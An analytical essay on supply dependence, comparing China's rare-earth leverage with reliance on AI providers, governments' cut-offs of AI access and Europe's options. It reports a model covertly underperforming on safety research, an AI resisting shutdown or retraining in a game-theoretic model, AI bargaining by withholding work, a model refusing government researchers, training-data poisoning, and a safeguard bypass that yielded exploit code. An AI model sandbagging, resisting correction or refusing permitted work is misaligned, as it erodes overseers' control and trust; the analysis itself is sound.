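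In C3 Solutions' *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat* (October 2026), David Kemp argues that China built up its minerals industry mainly for the economic benefits. Using it as a weapon would sacrifice those benefits, so he expects that loss to limit how far China will go.

China has a reason besides political leverage to limit exports of heavy rare earths, because it imports much of its own supply from Myanmar. Rebels there seized important mines in late 2024, and in March 2025 Chinese imports from the area were 89% lower than a year earlier. China restricted its exports of heavy rare earths the next month. American tariffs better explain the timing, but a wish to keep scarce material at home could help explain why the controls have lasted.

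Kemp's argument about cost is stronger for a total ban than for the way China now uses its controls. China keeps nearly all of its revenue because it sells finished magnets freely to most countries and withholds a few materials from a few buyers.

The record since 2010 also suggests that high prices aren't enough to replace a supplier. In Vekasi's tests, changes in the relative price of Chinese material had no clear effect on how widely Japan or the United States spread its imports. The price spike helped Molycorp reopen Mountain Pass, but prices then collapsed and the company went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas faced the same collapse and survived, partly because its Japanese lenders gave it more time to repay. Molycorp also had technical problems and heavy debts, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the idea that new suppliers need support after prices fall.

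Using its leverage in 2010 did not weaken China's position worldwide either. Its share of production of sintered magnets, the main type of strong magnet, rose from about 50% in 2005 to 94% in 2024. Only Japan took significant steps to reduce its reliance on China. The later restrictions seem to have alarmed more governments, so the response may be larger this time.

Even when customers succeed in replacing a supplier, the new supply comes too late for the dispute that prompted it. Magnets stopped arriving in April 2025 and the two countries made their London deal in June, but a new refinery or magnet factory takes at least two years to build. A supplier can win one dispute after another while its customers build alternatives, although it has to expect fewer customers afterward.

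### What the remedies cost

A stockpile is the only remedy that works on this timescale, though once it runs out the buyer is as dependent as before. The IEA's estimate of $200 million for a year's reserve is far less than the roughly $60 billion of investment, over ten years, needed to produce enough for all demand outside China. The contents matter as much as the size, because a country without magnet factories can't do much with oxide, and many magnets fit only one kind of motor. China's limits on how much each customer can buy also make a reserve hard to fill quickly.

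Subsidies and price guarantees are meant to ensure there is a supplier when the reserve runs out. They protect a new plant from being undercut, but nobody can know in advance how much they will cost taxpayers. Kemp is wary of them for this reason, and argues that subsidised Chinese minerals are a gift to American buyers as long as they keep arriving. Higher rare earth prices would cost consumers little, however. If rare earths cost six times as much, the $20 worth in an ordinary $40,000 car would cost $120. Carmakers could afford that, but a motor maker that paid the higher price when its competitors did not would lose orders to them.

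Japan has spread the cost by investing with companies abroad and taking a share of their output. The foreign projects Sanderson lists total roughly $525 million since 2011, far less than the United States committed in two years, though Japan also spent heavily at home. In March 2026 Lynas agreed to a new contract for 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a year, with a minimum price of $110 a kilogram. If the market price fell to $73, Lynas would receive $185 million a year more than it would at the market price.

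Allies that buy together can give a new plant enough orders to reach an efficient size, but they can also compete for its output. For example, Lynas has agreed to supply up to 75% of its heavy rare earth oxides to Japan.

Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, proposes a system that would adjust automatically to Chinese prices. In its simplest form, the system requires importers to hand in a certificate for every unit they bring in. Exporters receive a certificate for every unit they sell abroad, and the government auctions a fixed number of additional ones. Imports therefore can't exceed exports plus the number of certificates auctioned.

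Suppose a country uses 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year and wants to make at least 3,000 of them itself. It auctions certificates to import the other 7,000 tonnes. If Chinese magnets cost $50 a kilogram and domestic ones $70, certificates will sell for about $20 a kilogram, since importers will pay up to the difference. With no exports, buyers pay $200 million a year more than they would if all their magnets were Chinese. The government collects $140 million of this from the auction, and the other $60 million covers the higher cost of domestic production.

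A subsidy of $20 a kilogram would achieve the same result at the same cost of $60 million, paid by taxpayers. But if the Chinese price dropped to $40, the subsidy would be too small and domestic factories would lose their customers. The price of certificates, however, would rise to $30, so the factories would keep their customers. That would reassure investors worried about being undercut, and the government wouldn't need to guess the right rate.

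The system is still a theoretical proposal, and it would work badly if a country introduced it too early. With no domestic factories, a 30% target would create the shortage it was meant to prevent, so the government would have to tighten the limit as plants opened. It would also have to count magnets inside imported motors and cars. Otherwise companies could avoid the certificates by importing finished motors, and the country would lose its motor makers as well.

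## Applying the idea of dependence to AI

People who worry about dependence on AI often treat three kinds of dependence as one. A country can rely on foreign AI companies, an organisation can rely on a single provider, and people can rely on AI systems to do work they used to do themselves. In each case, a different party could withhold something and so might gain leverage.

When a country relies on foreign AI companies, those companies' home government holds most of the leverage. The United States could order its AI companies to stop serving another country's firms and public agencies, or make them apply for licences, as it already does with sellers of advanced chips. The companies would lose customers and might object, but they would have to comply.

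When an organisation relies on one AI provider, the provider can close the organisation's account, raise the price or retire the model its software was built on. The two may well be in the same country, and the provider usually wants money or compliance with its terms of use, not a political concession.

When people rely on AI systems themselves, it is less clear who would withhold the service. A company that switches off its model is using its own leverage, not the model's. To have leverage, the model would have to hold back its work to get something. As AI takes over people's work, employers and governments also rely less on people, so people have less to withhold.

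### When AI is a strategic asset

Governments tend to call any important technology strategic. Ding and Dafoe use a narrower definition:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military value. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others, so the firm or military service making a decision doesn't take full account of it. Nationalization is the degree to which that effect falls on one country more than on its rivals. Because the terms are multiplied, a low score on any one keeps the result low. Wheat is important, for example, but Ding and Dafoe don't count it as strategic, because countries can buy it on an open and competitive market.

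Suppose a hospital uses one company's AI to read scans. Losing access would cost the hospital $2 million before it could switch, and keeping a second provider ready would cost $300,000 a year. The backup pays for itself only if the chance of a cut-off is above 15% a year. But if every hospital in the region uses the same AI, they all lose it at once and none can take the others' patients. If that raises the total harm to $6 million per hospital, the region benefits from the backups whenever the chance is above 5%. At 10%, a hospital looking only at its own costs would go without a backup, even though the region would be better off if every hospital had one.

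Ding and Dafoe's test for dependency (an essential good, few substitutes and a concentrated supply) applies to things a country has to keep buying. Oil is the classic case, because economies burn so much that it is hard to stockpile. AI that runs on the developer's servers is similar, since a user who loses access can no longer run the model. The test doesn't apply to an open-weight model that the user has already downloaded.

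AI therefore meets the test for some uses and not others. A company that uses AI to draft letters can switch to another model or write them itself, but a bank may have tested its fraud checks with only one model and have no staff left who can do the checks by hand. If most of a country's banks are in that position and their models all come from one foreign country, the supplying country's government has a chokepoint.

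The supplier can also be domestic. In 1988 the American company Avtex announced that it was closing. It was the only maker of a rayon fibre that the United States needed for missiles and rockets, and the existing supply would have run out before the government could approve a replacement. Officials negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

Ding and Dafoe thought dependency got too large a share of the attention paid to AI. They considered AI strategic mainly because, like electricity, it could raise productivity across the whole economy. They wrote before millions of people began using chatbots at work, so dependency probably matters more now. But a government that avoids dependency by keeping out foreign AI also gives up its benefits. Churchill similarly had to weigh faster ships with a longer range against reliance on distant oilfields when he considered converting the British navy from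 coal to oil.

### How far the comparison with manufacturing goes

American companies came to rely on Chinese magnets through separate choices that each made sense, and the hospitals in the example come to rely on AI in the same way. Competition can push firms to rely on AI even more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that firms that insist on close human oversight will lose out to firms that let AI make more of the decisions. Because a handful of companies make the strongest models, many of these separate choices lead to reliance on the same few suppliers.

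Skills can also disappear, as they did when American rare earth plants closed, and researchers have begun to measure this loss in people who use AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will spend less on teaching it. A country could then run short of skilled people before AI can do their work.

The comparison is weaker on how quickly a supplier can cut off its customers and how quickly they can recover:

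| | Rare earth magnets | Hosted AI | Open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before a cut-off hurts | Weeks, as stocks run out | Hours | Existing copies keep working |
| Can the user keep a reserve? | Yes | No | Yes, by keeping a copy |
| Time for a new supplier to catch up | Years | Months | Months |
| What the supplier loses | Little revenue | The customer's fees | It can withhold only later versions |

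An AI provider can end hosted access within hours, as a suspension in June 2026 showed, and customers cannot stockpile the answers they will need later. But the damage also depends on how long it takes to switch suppliers. A firm that needs five days to move to a rival model loses five days of the work the AI was doing, while a car plant whose magnet supply is cut off can lose weeks of production even if it has some magnets in stock.

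The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months, so a government that withholds its companies' newest models mostly denies other countries a few months of progress. This delay matters little for office work but could matter a great deal for finding security flaws before an attacker does.

A country that has copied an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced ones. Chips last for years, so a ban on selling them would at first limit growth in the country's use of AI but not stop its existing use. Making chips also takes minerals that China supplies, such as gallium, which gives it some leverage over the American AI industry. Ding and Dafoe note that the United States could hurt its own firms by using its leverage. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment when they wrote, and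 restricting sales to China could hand business to European and Japanese competitors.

An AI supplier can also do harm without cutting off access. Ding and Dafoe mention the risk that an adversary will tamper with a product earlier in the supply chain. Changing a single example in the training data can plant a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later. Keeping a copy of the model doesn't protect against this, because the copy has the flaw too.

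### When governments and firms need people less

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much governments and firms rely on people. They argue that these institutions have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need contributes more than deliberate steering does, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

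American workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose much of the income that pays for this spending, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live off oil revenue as a partial precedent, because governments that depend less on taxes can give their citizens less attention.

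In Emerson's terms, people have power over institutions to the extent that those institutions depend on them. Suppose a firm earns 100 with its workers and 20 without them. The workers can press for up to 80 by threatening to strike. If AI lets the firm earn 90 without them, they can press for at most 10, even if nobody intended to reduce their leverage.

But being needed doesn't by itself give people leverage. Plantation owners in the American South needed enslaved workers but treated them brutally, because they could force them to work. Workers gain from being needed only if they are free to refuse, and that freedom depends on law and politics as well as economics. So there may be ways to protect people whose work nobody needs, most likely ownership, voting and law.

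People could own the AI systems, for example through pension funds, and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich this way, but expect them to have less and less say over what the economy produces. If the government owned the systems and handed out the income, citizens would depend on the government, which would no longer need their taxes. Private ownership spread across the population would reduce that problem, but owners would still rely on the government to enforce their property rights.

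Voting gives people some power whether or not they work. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI systems to write laws and even to explain what the law is. Both examples also come from societies that run on people's work, so neither shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work were necessary.

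The law could reserve some jobs for people, such as judging court cases or commanding the police, so that someone can still refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to work against such limits, since a country that keeps people in its armed forces may lose to one that does not. This is a serious problem for weapons for use against other armies, but less of one for courts and police, because keeping human judges doesn't make a country lose a war.

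Kulveit and colleagues also warn that these protections may fail together. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence government policy and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people could lose an important source of leverage. Their case that the loss would be permanent is weaker, because it assumes that voters and governments would not act while they still could.

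### Whether an AI system could bargain

To use people's reliance as leverage, an AI system would need a goal that people could advance by giving in to its demand. It would also have to withhold its work, make the demand known and be hard to replace. The main obstacle at present is replacement, because the developer can retrain the system or go back to an earlier version, and many customers can switch to a rival.

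Greater reliance on AI systems could make them harder to correct long before any of them could bargain. A company that would lose half its output by switching off a model might put up with behaviour it would not otherwise accept. Many copies of one model might also refuse the same task without coordinating, because they all have the same training.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, discusses OpenAI's finding in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This differs from bargaining because the model demanded nothing, and a threat can't change a decision if nobody hears it. OpenAI searched the model's reasoning records for signs that it was strategically obstructing the research and found none, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology news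 site IT之家. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Still, the finding points to a difference from manufacturing, because a manager may not notice that a model has done less than it could, while a carmaker can count the magnets that arrive.

### Whether trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future AI systems that can carry out long plans and whose goals partly conflict with people's. Under current law such a system would be its owner's property, and the owner would have good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can try to destroy or permanently disempower the other. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

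| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI and people each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because there might be no court left to enforce it after an attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right against deletion would work, since it helps the AI only at people's expense and people might later revoke it. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce the deal.

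In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

This total treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that trade takes longer to win out, but with their numbers it can rule out peace altogether. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to a side than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only

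3 / 0.001 = 3,000

which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade wins only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The result would be more robust if the gains from trade grew over time, and less so if each side thought the other might attack.

Even without discounting, war is a possible outcome in the model, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by waiting. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but think that the larger rewards of peace favour cooperation and that granting rights would signal people's good intentions. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between countries, including a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies for this view as against it. Katherine Barbieri co-wrote that review, but her own study of 1870 to 1938 suggested the opposite.

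The argument also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of paid work by doing it, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. Similarly, an AI system that was short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, because people don't run on chips.

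But people do need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Even when trade is possible, people might not earn enough to live on, especially if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. And if Copeland is right that expectations about future trade matter more than current trade, the danger could begin as soon as an AI system expected human work to lose its value.

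Peace could also come on bad terms for people. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But if the AI side's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from fighting and people only 8%, so a peaceful split would leave people with between 8% and 28%.

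Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, partly because this could shift the balance of power quickly. But the rights they propose would also add to an AI system's leverage. A system that can make contracts can refuse them, and one that owns property can hold out for better terms. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could recognise these rights only while AI systems refrain from using their wealth to become more dangerous. To enforce that condition, a government might have to act against systems that do much of the country's work, and the more people relied on them, the more disruptive this would be.

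## What happened when access to AI was cut off

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable AI model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the general public for purchase and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations that use it to find and repair security flaws. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using either version, and within hours neither was available to anyone.

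### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers that evening. Its older models kept working. A US official confirmed the order, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. National Law Review describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular AI model.

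Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then ran the same tests on less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, and they found the same vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can be slow to deal with a minor flaw.

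The models came back at different times and on different terms:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Government approves its return to a list of organisations |
| June 30 | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| July 1 | Back worldwide | Approved US organisations only |
| September 10 | Already back | European Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency has it |

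Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for nineteen days. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and Sobhan (2026) rounds it up to about three weeks in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

In a letter of June 26, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed organisations and their foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

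Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, although it also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to some future models, prompt warnings about serious safeguard failures, and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended cooperation already under way. Still, the cut-off began as a security measure and ended with concessions from Anthropic, not from any of the countries that had lost access. Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell, so the government had leverage over the supplier.

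### When Europe regained access

European customers could use Fable 5 from July 1, like everyone else, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had never had Mythos 5. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Boursorama, was therefore wrong about Fable 5 and misleading about Mythos 5 when it said the European Union could not use the technology again until September.

Anthropic offered ENISA access after a meeting with the European Commission on May 29. An ENISA official said at the time that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On July 1, the day Fable 5 returned, the Commission said the invitation had still not led to access (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). On September 10, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. A newer version,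 Mythos 5.1, existed by then, but ENISA did not get it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

The export controls caused only part of that delay of more than three months. The two sides had also argued over the type and scope of ENISA's access. The agency may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

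### A shutdown without a demand

The suspension showed that a government can cut off worldwide access to a widely used AI model in an evening, but it was not a case of a government using that power to get something from another country. The US government said it acted because of a flaw in the model's safeguards, and it asked Europe for nothing. Grimm argues in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that officials wanted to shut the model down for everyone, including Americans, and that export controls were the easiest legal way to do it.

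This reading explains the shutdown better than it explains how access returned. Export control law treats nationals and foreigners differently, so when access to Mythos 5 returned, approved American organisations got it first. During those weeks, a European bank trying to find its security flaws before an attacker did was at a disadvantage, even if nobody in Washington intended it.

The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, while Fable 5 was still off or only just returning. According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, France had been blocking membership and dropped its objections after informal assurances that the EU wouldn't have to copy American controls on chip exports. On this account, joining was not the concession that the dates alone might suggest.

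The suspension was also a poor test of how much harm a cut-off does. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's previous models were still available. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Fortune, 2026). In Germany, heise online's *Europe can and must break free from AI dependencies* described the loss to everyday cybersecurity work as minor, because few organisations had prepared the data and procedures needed to use such a model. Suddenly losing every Anthropic model after a year of building software around them would do more harm.

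### The Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic

A government can also come to depend on an AI company. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that American defence and intelligence agencies used them for planning and analysis. But Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

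Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. The two sides' stated positions on these uses were nearly the same, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may write limits on them into a contract with the military.

On March 3, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which let the department keep the company's products out of its contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

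- In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation.
- On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", while the California case turned on a law about adversaries.

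The appeals court cited cases in which Claude would not answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic's position that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Department of War feared that a model might refuse during an operation and that people might die as a result (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

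That ruling comes close to treating dependence itself as the danger. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the legal question is whether a supplier could deny or limit a function the government needs, whatever the supplier's motives. Almost any company that sells AI with conditions attached could do that.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court hadn't decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

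Anthropic kept its limits, and the department gave up the product rather than accept them. The department gave itself until September 30, nearly seven months, to end its work with Anthropic, which suggests that removing a model from military systems takes much longer than switching chatbots. The June suspension looks more like a security measure, however clumsy, than further punishment for the dispute, although the timing makes punishment a fair suspicion. The export controls ended within three weeks, once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, while the blacklisting continued.

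### What users lost in Italy

There are much better measurements of lost access from an older case. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Here a government cut off its own citizens' access to a foreign product, but the effect on users was much the same as if the supplier had chosen to do it.

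The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They used data on the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared how output changed after the ban in Italy and in other European countries, and attributed the difference to the ban. They found that the ban cut Italian output by around 50% in the first two working days, and that output then recovered.

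Many people in Italy evidently got ChatGPT back by pretending to be abroad, since searches there for tools that disguise a user's location rose sharply, as did use of Tor, a network that does the same thing. The recovery therefore doesn't show that programmers quickly learned to work without ChatGPT. Disguising their location would not have helped users in June 2026, when Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere.

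The 50% figure is also less reliable than it looks. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis using daily data on over 36,000 GitHub users. They found that without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The larger study is probably the better guide, and it suggests that losing ChatGPT in 2023 was a nuisance for some programmers and helped others. ChatGPT was then much weaker than today's AI tools, which can do a day's programming on their own.

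Investors took the ban more seriously. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that during the ban, shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI returned roughly 9% less than shares in less exposed ones. But share prices reflect expectations, and investors may have feared that the ban would last or that Italy would regulate AI harshly for years.

Technical outages are useful to researchers because nobody plans them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages, particularly in companies that had just released news. Some investors had apparently been using the chatbot to interpret the news and traded less without it. An outage lasts only hours, so researchers can use it to measure sensitivity but can learn almost nothing from it about vulnerability.

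No comparable study of the June 2026 suspension seems to have appeared by early December, and one would be difficult to design. Kreitmeir and Raschky could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries, but Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone at once. A researcher would have to compare people who had started using it in its first three days with people who hadn't, and those early users were probably unusual in other ways.

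### Restrictions on Chinese users and the fallback they turned to

American AI companies have long restricted Chinese customers on their own initiative. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers from building software on its models. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies immediately offered those developers cheap or free use of their own models and help switching.

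Anthropic went further in September 2025 and refused service to any company more than half owned by firms from China or other places it doesn't serve, wherever that company operates. The US government applied a similar ownership test to its blacklist later the same month. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That was a real cost, whereas China lost little by withholding rare earths. Anthropic also got no concession in return. The companies wanted to keep the technology away from a rival and did not offer to restore access in exchange for anything.

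China's developers have meanwhile become the main source of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

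Given those lags, a user who lost Fable 5 for good in June would have had an open replacement of similar overall quality by about September, but would still be waiting in December for one as good at finding security flaws. Kimi K2.7 could already do the particular task in Amazon's report, so there was no wait for that. Both lags are based on tests and do not include the time an organisation needs to check that its own software still works with another model. They also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies keep to themselves.

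### Distillation

Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Distillation is common and lawful, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

It also weakens the comparison with physical goods. Buying magnets doesn't bring a carmaker any closer to making them, but an AI customer can use the answers it buys to build a competing model, and so keeps some ability to produce the answers it will need later.

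Blocking Chinese users has not stopped Chinese developers from gaining access to US AI models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

An American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, open-weight models stay close behind only because American companies keep selling access to the models they are distilled from. A country that plans to fall back on open-weight models would then still depend indirectly on the United States, and those models would fall further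 behind if American companies found a way to stop distillation.

### Europe's options

Europe depends on foreign suppliers for cloud services and advanced chips as well as AI models. It has about 5% of the world's data-centre capacity, while the United States has about 75%, and three American companies share around 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to the AFP report on Boursorama. Europe makes none of the most advanced AI chips, but the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print chips.

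Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, wants Europe to build its own leading models. In May 2026 he told French lawmakers that Europe had two years to act (French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*). ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports his later argument that the owner of a closed model can cut off access without notice, and that Europe will get only second-rate export versions unless it builds its own. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because Mistral sells AI models, but the June suspension supports his point about access being cut off.

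The cost of European independence in AI is harder to defend. A study commissioned by CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American, estimated it at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. The policy analyst Anton Leicht estimated the cost of a leading AI developer outside the United States at $500 billion and called anything less self-deception. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj admires Leicht's essay but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing.

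A country that mainly fears a cut-off needs a model good enough to keep hospitals and banks running, and it can already download several. It doesn't need to spend these sums on a frontier model. Europe lacks the computing power to run the downloaded models and people who know how, so spending on those would probably improve its security more than funding a new competitor to Anthropic. The main reason to train some European models anyway is that a developer may have planted hidden flaws in a model that others download.

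Leicht instead proposes that Europe trade its strengths for reliable access to AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their economies and governments. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that shared values have not kept alliances stable, so allies should rely on "hard leverage and mutual dependency". The United States would build the models, Europe would supply factories and industrial expertise, and each would hesitate to cut off the other.

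Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, replies that Europe would lose its bargaining power by taking the deal. Suppose a German machine maker earns €50 million a year with an American model and could earn €46 million with the next best. The supplier can charge it at most €4 million extra. After five years of building its records and production around that model, the machine maker might earn only €30 million if it left, so the supplier could charge up to €20 million extra. Caffarra doubts that any contract would hold for that long, and points out that app store and search engine companies made similar promises of fair terms to European businesses.

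Caffarra's argument is persuasive about factories but less so about ASML. Chipmakers will keep needing machines and servicing from ASML, so the Netherlands could still withhold them in ten years. But a factory's know-how may be worth little as leverage once a supplier's model has absorbed it. Caffarra also assumes that a firm commits to one model. Sylvain Duranton of the consultancy BCG told AFP that many European companies use platforms that offer American, Chinese and European models side by side, and run their most sensitive work on their own servers. A machine maker that did this would keep its alternative close to €46 million, but would integrate less deeply with any one model.

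Reiners thinks the fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. He argues that the White House has ways to coerce its allies without ordering America's most profitable companies to stop selling. He wants Washington to guarantee Europe's access, partly because the United States wants European help in breaking China's hold on critical minerals. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked for such a guarantee when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but he did not get one.

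Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model predicts that a dominant country would gain from a promise of this kind, because customers who trust it have less reason to build alternatives. But the promise is hard to make believable when the commerce secretary has reserved the right to rewrite the list of approved users at any time. A treaty or an act of Congress would bind a government more tightly than a letter. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* more modestly proposes a transatlantic forum where governments could settle such conflicts before anyone switches off a model.

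Reiners also points out that the administration relaxed its limits on selling Nvidia chips to China in 2025 because it feared losing customers to Huawei. Europeans who want a guarantee may therefore have to show that they could switch to other suppliers. The EU and Canada have begun to discuss working together to find alternatives to American AI.

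## Experiments on skills after using AI

An organisation that loses its AI models can rely on its staff instead only if they can still do the work. Researchers test this by letting people use AI and then taking it away. Most of the randomised trials last an hour or two and measure whether people learned something new. There is much less evidence on whether experienced people lose skills they already had.

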